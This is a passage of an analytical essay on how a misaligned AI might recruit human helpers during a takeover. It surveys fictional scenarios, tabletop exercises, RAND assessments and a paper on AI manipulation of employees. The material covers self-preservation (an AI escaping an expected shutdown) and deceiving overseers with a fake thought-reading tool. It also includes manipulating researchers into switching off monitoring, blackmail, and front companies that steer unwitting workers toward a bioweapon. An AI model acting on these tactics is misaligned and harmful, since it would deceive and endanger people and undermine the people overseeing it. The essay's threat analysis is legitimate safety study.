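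The comparison with Cortés and Pizarro is weaker at the start, when recruitment is hardest. Cortés had 500 armed men and could win a fight before anyone joined him, and Pizarro needed soldiers to capture the Inca emperor. An AI without robots has to find its first allies before it has won any physical fight. Those allies can also switch off its servers more easily than local people could defeat Spanish cavalry.

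Kokotajlo thinks the locals misjudged the conquistadors because they had no experience of such encounters. Modern governments know what happened to Tlaxcala and have plenty of other history to learn from, although they have no experience of negotiating with an AI.

An AI's allies would also have more to lose than the Spaniards' allies did. The Spaniards lived off tribute and forced labour, which gave them a reason to keep the population alive and to leave local elites in place. Patel points out that AIs may have no such reason. Once robots can do the work, the human allies have nothing left to offer the AI.

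A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argues that the conquistadors were lucky, because European diseases, above all smallpox, had already broken the American empires. If he is right, the lesson applies mainly to a world already in chaos. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat saying so, then withdrew it after reading more. His best counterexample is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague, although he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro and aimed only to hold ports.

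### What rivalry between states does to the argument

Rival states play little part in Karnofsky's essay. By 2036, governments could have spent years competing for chips, energy and engineers. One that was falling behind might see its rival's lead as a threat to its survival, and might steal the rival's technology or sabotage its data centres. The first human-level AI might then belong to a defence ministry, or to a company that takes orders from one, and its copies might spend their first year working on weapons and surveillance.

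The AIs would also be less useful at first than their numbers suggest. A manager who suddenly receives a million new workers has to find work for them and somebody to check it. A new drug needs trials, and a new machine needs a factory and customers. The leading country might have only a year or two before its rivals caught up, so the AIs might not earn a fortune in time.

These objections weaken the figure of 300 million more than they weaken the conclusion. Karnofsky's second scenario also ends with a huge number of copies, but it starts with one AI and a few allies, who can add computers as the money comes in. Rivalry between countries could even make recruitment unnecessary. A government that fears an attack on its AI programme might build a hardened site with its own power supply and staff it with isolated, patriotic people. The site would suit an AI well as a headquarters, and soldiers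 would defend it from foreigners without ever having agreed to help an AI.

Rivalry also creates the desperate governments that Shulman's AI would approach. But a private landlord would find it harder to keep a data centre secret, because rival intelligence agencies would be looking for such sites.

The weakest premise is that AIs everywhere would work together. Karnofsky uses it to answer the objection that many companies and governments with AI would keep one another in check. Cooperation is more plausible among near-identical copies from one company than among systems that hostile states have built and trained to defeat each other. If those systems don't cooperate, a government that receives an offer from an escaped AI can ask its own AI to assess the offer.

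## How do the detailed stories of 2025 and 2026 recruit people, step by step?

In the detailed stories of 2025 and 2026, most of the people who help a misaligned AI think they are doing an ordinary job. They train a model, run an experiment, take advice from an assistant or build a factory for good pay. Few knowingly help an AI take power, and those who do usually join late. The stories follow their AIs for months or years, so they need more detail about the helpers than Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, which required only one stranger to handle a parcel.

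### Front companies first, survivors later

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) follows a misaligned AI called U3 from its training to the end of human government. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story his worst nightmare rather than a prediction. He didn't expect progress to be as fast as the story describes, and the dates he gives for the attack have now passed.

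U3's first helpers are the staff of OpenEye, the company that trains it. Their aim of building a more capable model also serves U3's goals, so for months it only has to do good research and hide those goals. The staff know that they are working with an AI but don't know its goals, which makes them the same kind of unwitting helper as the man who photographs a building for an AI agent.

By March 2026, U3 secretly controls OpenEye's computers and wants copies of itself elsewhere. Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, has an informant inside the company and has already stolen earlier models. U3 handles OpenEye's security, so it stops doing that job and makes sure the informant gets a compressed copy of it. Within months, Israel, China and Russia are all running U3, and a copy reaches the internet while Russian hackers are testing it on a hastily built server. U3 doesn't have to persuade any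 of these spies, who are eager to steal it. They know they are taking an AI but don't suspect that it wanted them to.

The escaped copies earn money from remote jobs, trading and scams, and U3 sets up several biotechnology companies as fronts, each with real employees, a real board of directors and full legal standing. Clymer calls this step "stupidly easy", because in early 2026 few people would guess that an articulate chief executive on a video call was an AI. The directors don't know that an AI controls the company or what the company is for. Gwern's Clippy rejected this kind of business because people work too slowly, but U3 can accept the delay because many of its experiments take days however fast it thinks.

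The companies open laboratories in countries with weak regulation. In Moscow, workers in their twenties receive instructions through earbuds and wear headsets that film what they see. They think they have joined an exciting start-up seeking a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but they are developing a biological weapon. Clymer doesn't say whether they know that the voice is an AI's. They might know and not mind, because OpenEye has by then released an assistant called Nova, and it is no longer unusual for an AI to direct people's movements this way.

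One morning, the workers find that a test animal has died horribly overnight. They conclude that they haven't found the cure yet, and the story doesn't follow them any further. A commenter on the story objected that people couldn't make a biological weapon without knowing it. The plan could fail if even one employee understood what the dead animal meant and told someone. If the laboratories employ 100 people who each independently have a 1% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

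Before using the weapon, U3 tries to weaken the United States and China by starting a war between them. It sends a message to an assistant in the Chinese leadership's compound, saying that a senior party member needs a memo about an invasion of Taiwan. The assistant leaves the memo in an office, where a CIA informant collects it. Both think they are doing their normal work. U3 also spreads the invasion rumour through Chinese aides it is blackmailing. Clymer doesn't say what U3 threatens them with or who they think is behind the threats.

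A US naval officer then receives an order to attack, in what sounds like a commander's voice. The officer checks the order, but U3 has broken into military communications and the authentication codes match, so he approves the strike. The strike surprises the president, but he decides not to admit a mistake and persuades Congress to authorise a war.

Clymer doesn't mention some of the helpers this plot needs. Somebody has to carry the weapon to the places where U3 releases it, and somebody has to build the hidden bases that U3 has prepared on every major continent. Robots could hardly do all this, because people in the story still outnumber them by a million to one in August 2026, which would mean about 8,000 robots worldwide. The builders could be unwitting employees like the laboratory workers, but it is harder to think of an innocent explanation for the couriers.

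U3 first asks for help openly when it approaches criminal groups and cult leaders, whom it picks because they are easy to manipulate. It gives them vaccines or protective suits before the attack. Once the economy has collapsed, it messages them, offering to save them if they join it and help build a better world. The recruits come to its bases, set up production lines for radios, cameras and vaccines, and live under constant surveillance. Clymer doesn't say how much they know when they join, but a gang leader who received a protective suit in the post before anyone fell ill has good reason to suspect that U3 was behind the attack.

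U3 then reveals itself to heads of state and offers them vaccines and resistant crops if they surrender. Some refuse, but the Russian government tests the samples and accepts. The leaders who accept are the first helpers in the story who certainly know both that they are dealing with an AI and that it is taking over. They are coerced into helping because their people are dying.

By January 2027, only 3% of humanity is alive. U3's human soldiers collect starving survivors and tell them "We had to do it", because otherwise other AIs with "colder, more alien goals" would have. U3 relies on human labor until 2031, when robots outnumber human workers. It could then kill everyone, but it keeps the survivors comfortable under glass domes because this takes few resources and it still has a trace of morality. The recruits had trusted U3 to keep them alive, and it does, though they had no way to check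 this beforehand.

### Sable and its many small helpers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares spread the work among far more people in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SuperSummary's study guide summarises chapters 7 to 9, which tell the story of a misaligned AI called Sable. Sable's maker, Galvanic, sets it to work on mathematical problems overnight. While solving them, Sable repeats certain thoughts so that the next day's training will strengthen them. The engineers like the results and carry out the training, which prepares later copies to follow Sable's plan.

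Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, and Sable steals a copy of itself and runs it elsewhere. When Galvanic prepares a smaller version for the public, Sable secretly replaces it with a version Sable designed. This version, Sable-mini, lets Sable watch almost everyone and decide how to manipulate them. The study guide rarely mentions what the helpers believe, so the last column below is partly inference.

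| Who helps | How Sable gets their help | What they probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Galvanic's engineers and customers | It works well as a product | That it is an AI, but not what it wants |
| Corporate spies, in one version of the theft | They want to steal secrets anyway | That they are robbing Galvanic |
| Isolated people | Friendship | Not what Sable wants from them |
| People who front its social media accounts | Unspecified | That they are speaking for somebody else |
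| Lobbyists | Influence | Which policy they are promoting |
| Criminal organisations | Advanced tools | The purpose of their own crimes |
| A go-between who houses robots in a remote barn | Unspecified | That the barn has robots in it |
| Laboratory researchers | Bribes | That they are breaking rules |
| Questionable foreign laboratories | Funding | What research they agreed to do |
| A virologist in San Francisco | A suggestion from his AI | He thinks he is making a beneficial virus |
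| The virologist's neighbours | A dare from an AI cult | That they are taking part in a dare |
| Most of humanity, after the outbreak | Treatment for a deadly disease | That an AI designs the treatment |

Sable also exploits some people only for their money. It cheats vulnerable people, and it takes remote freelance jobs, using generated video to pass the interviews.

Few of these helpers have to believe anything strange. The man with the barn resembles Yudkowsky's stranger with a parcel, and he might ask few questions as long as he is paid on time. Sable doesn't depend on any single person. To get access to biological laboratories, it bribes researchers, funds foreign institutes, promotes laboratory software that includes AI, and encourages laboratories to use robots at the same time. If one researcher turns down the bribe, the other three efforts continue, though he may report the offer.

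Yudkowsky and Soares often leave open which method works. Sable gets its first 2,000 chips through some combination of theft, fraud, blackmail and computing power diverted from its owners, much as the helper in the 2008 plan might be paid, blackmailed or fooled. They present the details as illustrations, and only the ending as a prediction. Leaving the method open makes the recruitment hard to refute, since a critic who rules out blackmail still has to rule out theft. It also makes the recruitment hard to assess, because a reader can't tell which helper the plan needs.

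The virologist is the most interesting of these people because he tells the authorities what happened. They arrest him after the virus escapes from his institute, and he says he was following his AI's suggestion. In the logs, the AI repeatedly warns him against the idea, so his story looks like an excuse. Readers may well distrust the logs, since Sable has already doctored Galvanic's. The neighbours are the closest the story comes to converts, but they are only accepting a dare when they play the bagpipes, which helps the virus spread. They apparently have no idea that anything depends on it.

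At this stage, Sable still needs people to run the power stations and factories, so it wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save rather than one that kills everyone. Once the disease has spread, people devote every suitable chip in the world to Sable-mini, which designs a personal treatment for each patient. Within a week, researchers have halved the time each patient takes. After six months, a tenth of humanity has died, and there are so few workers that nobody resists automation. Factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead.

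Hundreds of millions of people thus help Sable without being persuaded. A doctor who refused to use Sable-mini, for example, would be letting patients die. Saving lives is a stronger reason to cooperate than money or friendship, but Sable can't give people this reason until someone in a laboratory has made the virus.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, later retold the story in a 40-minute video. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists eight changes, mostly to how Sable thinks and trains itself. None directly concerns the human helpers, but one could affect them indirectly, because only the book's Sable is described as using other versions of itself, including the public Sable-mini. The video's makers say they also simplified or cut several plot points for length.

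### How an AI can win without looking for recruits

The AIs in *AI 2027* mostly don't have to recruit helpers, because the company and the government that own them keep giving them more power. Before the story splits into its two endings, a US company called OpenBrain builds a misaligned AI called Agent-4. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design its own successor as long as it looks trustworthy. US officials draw up a plan in case an AI escapes and allies itself with a foreign enemy, but Agent-4 doesn't need such an ally.

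The only convert in this part of the story is an AI-rights activist invented by OpenBrain's safety team, which tests an earlier model by pretending that the activist has got into the building and wants to free it. Real activists and spies would be less useful to Agent-4 than the ten members of the committee that decides whether OpenBrain should keep using it. This joint committee of company managers and government officials considers the evidence after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, is only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, so one member of the majority changing sides would have produced a tie.

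Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, then makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence. It builds a tool that supposedly reads an AI's thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every test but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, so its members are easily satisfied. They give Agent-5 more freedom to run data centres, develop products, lobby the government and work with the military.

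By December 2027, leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military commanders are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day. It gives them better advice than anyone else, and losing it would be like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. It also arranges exchanges of favours among them, and might occasionally blackmail a stubborn official if it is extremely sure it won't be caught. The officials know that an AI is advising them, but they don't know the purpose of its advice.

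*AI 2027* says in a note that it uses such ordinary methods because even a superintelligent AI might not be able to talk a typical person into betraying their country. Agent-5 instead repeats a story that many important people already believe, while those people have elections, jobs and China to worry about. *AI 2027* says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, which is a far weaker requirement than Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation. The plot depends more on the committee and the president continuing to choose the race with China over a pause.

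In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does not need large numbers of human workers until 2028. It persuades US commanders that China is developing terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell their own government the same about the United States. Both countries create special economic zones, where they waive many regulations and let AI plan the work. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. They do roughly what U3's laboratory workers do, but the arrangement is public and the government supports it. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

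After that, the AIs need people less and less, though they still need permission to build. They get it easily in 2029, because the early investors in the zones have become trillionaires. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. No human knowingly helps it at any stage.

### Escaped AIs that need partners

An AI that escapes from its company loses the committee, computers and official role it had there. Alvin Anestrand explores this in the Rogue Replication Timeline, a variant of *AI 2027* in which AIs begin copying themselves across the internet in mid-2026. He prepared for it by comparing earlier stories in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*. In one of those stories, *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, an AI called ALICE escapes from DeepMind. Riots follow, and some people start worshipping ALICE as a "digital god". It then contacts the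 US president with demands. The worshippers could become converts to its cause, although ALICE makes no evident effort to win them over.

In Anestrand's own story, people usually launch the rogue AIs. Somebody makes a capable model freely available, and others run it carelessly or send it out with instructions and some cryptocurrency. By November 2026, there are about 100,000 copies. Around 70% try to make money, and most of these pay part of it to the people or companies that launched them. Another 20% carry out cyberattacks and propaganda with initial resources from governments. So the typical rogue AI doesn't have to recruit its first human partner, because that partner launched it and expects something in return.

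About 3% of the copies, or 3,000, have destructive goals. Some of them contact terrorist groups and offer support. A group that accepts may well know it is dealing with an AI and understand the purpose of its own attack, but it doesn't need to know or share the AI's final goal. Anestrand doesn't describe these conversations.

He gives a clearer motive to a helper whom no AI approaches. In early 2027, a cloud company notices several accounts paying in cryptocurrency for enormous amounts of computing power, and realises that the customer may be Agent-2, a highly capable AI. If the company reports this, the authorities will probably confiscate the AI without compensation. To avoid that loss and make a profit, the company or one of its employees knowingly copies the AI and sells access to it on the dark web.

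Many countries then make it a crime to pay or assist rogue AIs and require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The AIs get around these checks by hacking or by getting people to help through "payment, persuasion, deception, or coercion". The Rogue Replication Timeline is vaguest here, since the phrase covers nearly every possible recruit and Anestrand gives no example.

A few million people also join several hundred thousand rogue AIs in campaigning for AI rights. These people know they are working with AIs, but most want legal rights for AIs rather than AI rule, so they are not converts. An AI looking for converts might still start with them. One commenter expected rogue AIs to put a notable share of their early effort into building human power bases. Anestrand agreed that some might, and said the rights movement was "kind of like that".

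Open recruitment matters much more in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down. If it escaped on its own, it would have few computers and no powerful allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it, much as U3 lets Mossad's informant take a copy. In China, it joins forces with its first real accomplice, DeepCent's misaligned AI, Deep-1. When both countries stop running Agent-4, it keeps copies of itself on cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud services.

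In November 2027, Agent-4 publishes itself online and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It acknowledges that it is an AI and that the United States ordered its shutdown, but claims the Americans got rid of it because it refused to serve their dominance. It admits that the leaders have reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust the United States even less. It tells them their countries can run it on their own computers, watch what it does and switch it off if they don't like it. It also mentions personal and political gain to leaders who might be tempted.

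The United States threatens sanctions and offers access to its own AI as an alternative. Its closest allies and several other countries accept. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, and cautiously begin using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. Shulman predicted that an escaped AI would approach countries that were behind in the technology, and Agent-4 does so on a large scale.

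Agent-4 also helps hackers, terrorist groups and criminal syndicates, partly because the harm they do makes governments desperate and more willing to hand over power. Some governments bring Agent-4 into their police work and see crime fall quickly. The criminals don't have to know that they are making Agent-4 more attractive to the police. If anyone traces a crime to Agent-4, it claims that somebody tampered with it.

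As tensions rise, many governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming their drones and missiles, and a few terrorist groups begin making biological weapons with its help. The support of more than a dozen governments gives Agent-4 a strong bargaining position, but it and its Chinese partner estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. They settle for a secret deal with the American AI that gives them three-quarters of space. The governments' leaders know that they are hosting an AI which another government considers dangerous, but they don't know about the takeover plan or the deal. They are still unwitting helpers, though they had far more warning than U3's laboratory workers.

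### When helpers learn whom they are serving

| Story | Main source of human help | When knowing helpers first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer's story | Ordinary jobs under false pretences | After the attack, when people need rescuing |
| The Sable story | A useful product and many small tasks | Never |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Officials who trust their adviser | Never |
| Rogue Replication Timeline | People who profit from rogue AIs | Perhaps among terrorist groups in late 2026 |
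| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Open offers to governments | Perhaps among terrorist groups in late 2027 |

Deception is the most common means of recruitment in these stories. The AIs usually deceive by letting people go on believing that a product is safe or that a job is what it appears to be, rather than by telling one person a brilliant lie. Payment is the second most common means, usually as a salary. Belief in the AI's cause matters little before the AI has won. This differs greatly from the box games and Bostrom's guards, where the AI had one conversation to win over someone who knew the danger.

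The AIs rarely threaten people before they have a weapon. U3 blackmails a few aides, Sable may use blackmail to get computing power, and Agent-5 might blackmail an official. No story shows any of these victims deciding whether to obey. Threats on the scale that Shulman imagined appear only in Clymer's story, after unwitting laboratory workers have made them possible.

Clymer's story and *AI 2027* both need a world in which people are used to taking orders from an AI. In Clymer's story, a laboratory worker with an earbud attracts no attention once Nova is everywhere. In *AI 2027*, a builder in an economic zone sees thousands of others wearing the same glasses. This makes both plots easier to believe than one in which people run errands for an anonymous stranger. But an AI that needed physical help before such jobs became normal would have to recruit people as an anonymous stranger.

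People sometimes discover early what they are dealing with. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers report their suspicions and somebody leaks their memo to the New York Times, but the committee still votes to keep Agent-4 running. In Anestrand's story, the cloud company recognises Agent-2 and puts it up for sale.

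## What do scenario exercises and institutional threat assessments assume about human helpers?

A player in a tabletop exercise, unlike a character in a story, can refuse the AI, bargain for better terms, or tell the rest of the table about the approach. If the AI's player wants the US president to postpone a shutdown, she has to persuade the person playing the president, who can ask his chief of staff what she is up to. If she wants a laboratory technician to unlock a door, usually nobody is playing the technician, so the umpire has to decide whether the approach succeeds, perhaps by rolling dice. The outcome then reflects what the umpire believes about technicians. If the umpire rolls for whether people agree but never for whether they inform on the AI, failed approaches have no consequences, and the AI's player can keep trying until somebody says yes.

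A person also has to play the AI in these exercises, as in the AI-box games, so a player who refuses the AI while acting as president might still give in to a more persuasive machine. The umpire can correct for this by ruling that the AI's argument works, but then that player can't refuse.

### Exercises about the race to build AI

AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times. Play begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* timeline. A US company has just built an AI that programs better than any person, and China has already stolen a copy. Spies and corrupt insiders often help with such thefts in takeover stories, but in this exercise the theft happens before play begins. Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion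 of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. The page doesn't mention whether the AIs recruited anyone.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one game. Dice rolls determined his character's values, which weren't evil but put its own survival above the good of humanity. Other players included a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Adler says his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Each half-hour round represented a few months, which leaves little time to play out recruitment. If the AI spent six weeks befriending a technician by e-mail, its player would have to cover that in a few minutes, along with everything else the AI was planning.

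In another game, held in Washington, the AI openly went rogue and the players spent several months unplugging every server in the world. By then, a much smarter AI was hiding on a few computers. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, an account by one of the players, reports that after the game the group largely agreed the AI would probably find a way to expand its power through "social engineering, or hacking, or something we'd never even think of". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information. Nobody had to play the people it would trick, so this was a shared expectation rather than a result of the game. The players had also switched off the AIs that could have competed with the rogue AI, so a person who received a strange offer from it would have had no AI assistant to consult.

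Persuasion did matter during play in at least one other run, in which a cautious China faced American companies that kept racing, and the AIs won easily. A participant concluded that an AI could take over through persuasion before it was superhumanly persuasive, because past a certain point everyone with power needs an AI adviser. The advisers used every conflict between humans to their own advantage. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game.

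These accounts describe an AI trying to influence presidents and company heads, the roles that participants play in the exercises. More than a dozen such exercises informed *AI 2027*, where the most important helpers are also officials, advised by an AI they trust. The choice of roles may be part of the reason these stories focus on leaders.

Intelligence Rising, which began as a free-form exercise in 2018, also has players represent powerful institutions. There are typically four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and large technology companies, and none represents an AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that a race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often give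 it low priority internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

None of the main findings Axios reports is about an AI recruiting people. The companies' behaviour still matters for recruitment, because a government that believed their assurances might keep a misaligned AI in use without the AI having asked for anything. The committee in *AI 2027* does roughly this.

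### RAND's silent insurgents

The US research organisation RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players advise the president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the series' Robot Insurgency scenario. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the committee of the government's most senior national security officials, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

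Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

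RAND scripted the AI's actions, so none of the players took its role. The AI also didn't communicate, so it couldn't make anyone an offer. The players wanted to understand its psychology so that they could talk to it, but the report doesn't mention the possibility that a gang or a foreign government was already doing so.

No human collaborators appear in the scenario. The agents seize factories, but the report doesn't say whether the workers left, resisted or kept working. RAND could leave this out because its AI controls robots and drones from the start, which gives it some of the physical capabilities that Karnofsky's AI lacks. In two of the four exercises, the players discussed the public, mainly as people who might panic or resist. Some players thought civilians should perhaps destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck systems the country needed.

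The players asked for several new capabilities and plans, including ways to shut down infected machines and a back channel to China. None was meant for finding people who were helping the AI. The closest was a way to trace the agents to their origin or owner. The players also noted that the government would depend on information from the companies that own the affected networks. The exercise takes for granted that these companies would share it. In Anestrand's story, a cloud company discovers a rogue AI and sells access to it instead of reporting it. Adding such a company to the exercise would test that assumption.

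The rest of the series has a similar viewpoint. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the same basic format for a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants again diagnose a crisis and recommend a response. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about people who misuse AI to create biological threats. In these, the AI helps people rather than recruiting them to help it. The exercises can show how officials might respond to a disaster, but an AI would look for its first accomplice before officials met to discuss a response.

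### Persuasion as a requirement for extinction

RAND's written assessment of AI and human extinction does include recruitment. Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the Robot Insurgency report, led the 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. It considers whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable, a technology news site, lists four things that the AI would need in any of these cases:

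- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery that computers control
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into taking actions, and to avoid detection

This is more useful than Bostrom's treatment of persuasion as a superpower, because it makes the ability a condition that might not hold. Anyone who thinks people would see through the AI has a reason to think extinction less likely. But the list doesn't specify whom the AI must persuade, which could differ a great deal between the three cases. Heating the climate, for example, would require mass-producing certain gases, so many people would have to build and run the factories unless robots could do it.

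The last two requirements are also in tension, because the AI needs people to act for it but must be able to survive without them. Its helpers would probably have to build or maintain the machines that replace them. They would have good reason to refuse if they understood this, so deception seems more likely to work than persuasion here.

Vermeer is doubtful about the danger, and writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns to him than AI doom. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* disputes his conclusion by starting from a world that an AI already controls. The AI could order part of the population to kill the rest, or give a small group a false reason to make weapons, and it could take as long as it liked.

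That reply is convincing about extinction after a takeover, since people have obeyed such orders before. It doesn't explain the takeover itself, because an AI that can give orders to a population has already found its first helpers. RAND's requirements don't explain it either, because an AI could take control and leave people alive, as U3 does in Clymer's story.

### The fugitive and the colleague

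METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis of rogue replication in 2024, co-written by Joshua Clymer, who later wrote the story about U3. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) summarises the danger that an AI copying itself without human control could spread across the internet, gather large resources and become a threat in its own right, able to pursue biological weapons or cyberwarfare. The summary mentions no human partners, but a rogue AI that needed physical work done would presumably have to find strangers to do it, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario did.

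80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses more recent work by METR on whether AIs can already start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, meaning copies that run without the company's permission. The suggested motive is that training rewards AIs for convincing people they have solved a problem, which may lead them to take extra computing power or cheat. METR found that agents often tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. But an AI can cheat on a test without human help, so this finding doesn't show whether it would try to recruit people.

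Dassanayake and colleagues consider accomplices inside the company that develops the AI. They focus on a misaligned AI that the company uses for its own research, and that needs an employee to widen its access, reveal sensitive information or copy the AI to an outside server.

Scenario exercises and institutional threat assessments claim that an AI would probably try to manipulate employees, because escaping its restrictions would help it with almost any goal and people are often the weakest part of a security system. It would also have many people to target, since staff at every level would use it. In laboratory tests, models have already hidden their aims and attempted blackmail when doing so served their goals.

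Their second claim, that manipulation would probably succeed within a few years unless companies prepared for it, is harder to support. The evidence comes mainly from persuasion experiments, and it has grown stronger since they wrote. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports a study of nearly 7,000 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts. But persuading someone to change her mind about a policy or give more to charity is different from persuading her to betray her employer. Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that the systems of 2025 were unlikely to be able to carry out an advanced manipulation attack, and that nobody had tested whether a model could talk people into disabling oversight or handing over its files.

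They also claim that success could be catastrophic. An employee might help the AI leave the company, after which it could do everything described in the rogue replication analysis. Or the AI might gradually persuade a team that careful testing was slowing their work, until nobody was watching the AI closely. Intelligence Rising gives this some support, since its companies often neglected safety under competitive pressure without any AI encouraging them.

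The paper gives unusually specific reasons why an employee might agree to help. The AI could learn something embarrassing about her and blackmail her. It could promise an ambitious engineer a large reward later, which assumes he would trust it to deliver. Or it could convince an employee that it deserves moral consideration and that its restrictions are wrong. An employee persuaded this way is an unwitting helper rather than a convert, unless she also understands that the AI wants power.

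In the most plausible of these examples, an AI does good work for a safety team for months, then asks for broader access to speed up the research. When the researchers hesitate to switch off some monitoring, it asks, "doesn't my track record demonstrate good faith?" Eventually they let it examine its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it says this will help it find vulnerabilities. There is no dramatic moment of betrayal, as each request resembles earlier ones that went well. The researchers know they are dealing with an AI but don't realize that its requests are leading to an escape.

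This may be hard for a monitoring system to detect, because a manipulative suggestion can look like useful advice and the AI can spread its effort over many conversations. The paper proposes that companies monitor conversations between AIs and staff, control what information passes between them, train employees to resist manipulation, and test whether a model can manipulate people. One example of a passing result is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. A model that succeeded exactly 0.1% of the time would still have about an 86% chance of at least one success in 2,000 independent attempts (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰), so the company would also need to catch the failed attempts.

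A fugitive AI that hires outsiders starts with almost none of these advantages. A stranger hasn't seen it do good work and isn't used to following its advice. The AI usually has to give him a new reason to act, such as money, and he may wonder why anyone would pay so well for an errand. But he probably hasn't had security training, and no employer is recording the conversation. The AI can also approach people in many countries and drop anyone who asks questions.

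An insider needs less persuading because she already benefits from the AI every day. She can also do more for it, since one engineer with the right permissions may be able to do what a hundred couriers could not. If she gets suspicious, she knows whom to tell, and the security team can check what she says against the logs. But acting on her report could mean taking the company's most useful system offline while its competitors keep working.

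## What would make an AI's offer believable to a recruit?

A person who does a job before being paid has to rely on the client's promise. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains why such promises are hard to make believable, even for someone who means to keep them. He begins with a legal privilege of companies, the right to be sued. A company that was immune to lawsuits would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other side would have no remedy if it cheated. A promise is credible only if the hearer has reason to expect it to be kept, either because breaking it would hurt the promiser or because the hearer can check.

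Nobody can currently sue an AI, but an AI can hire people through a front company. A clerk who rents storage space for the company can sue it for unpaid wages, no matter who secretly runs it. A burglar hired by an anonymous client can't sue for payment, and neither can a convert to the AI's cause who expects a reward after the takeover.

Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would promise not to inform on him, but once free he would have every reason to go to the police. The kidnapper therefore can't believe the promise, and both are worse off. An AI and its recruit each have this problem, because the recruit doubts the AI will pay and the AI doubts the recruit will stay quiet.

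Criminals regularly face the same problem, since they can't take a partner to court. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta studies how they communicate and build trust anyway. Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010) calls the Mafia a "hard case" for theories of trust, because its members have strong reasons to lie and everybody knows it. Criminals also have to worry that a partner is an undercover officer. In *A matter of mistrust*, an article for Canada's federal police (RCMP), the Oxford researcher Paolo Campana recalls that the FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent six years inside New York's Bonanno family under a false name. The burglar is therefore right to be wary of his anonymous client. An AI might prove that it isn't human by solving a very hard problem in seconds, but that wouldn't show that it intends to pay.

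### Payment now, payment later and a place in the new order

Suppose a client offers a man $50,000 for an illegal job. He thinks there is a 5% chance that he will lose the equivalent of $500,000, counting legal bills, lost earnings and what he would pay to stay out of prison, so his expected loss is $25,000.

If the AI pays the whole $50,000 fee upfront, the recruit only has to believe that the money is real and that the payment can't be reversed. The AI then takes the risk that he will keep the money and do nothing. An AI with plenty of stolen money might accept losing some of it to recruits who disappear.

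If the money comes afterwards, he has to estimate the chance *q* that the AI will pay. Accepting is worthwhile only if *q* × $50,000 is more than $25,000, so *q* has to be above one half. That is a lot of confidence to have in a stranger who can vanish. (This assumes that he weighs gains and losses only by their expected value. Someone who dreads prison would want better odds, and someone with urgent debts might take worse ones.)

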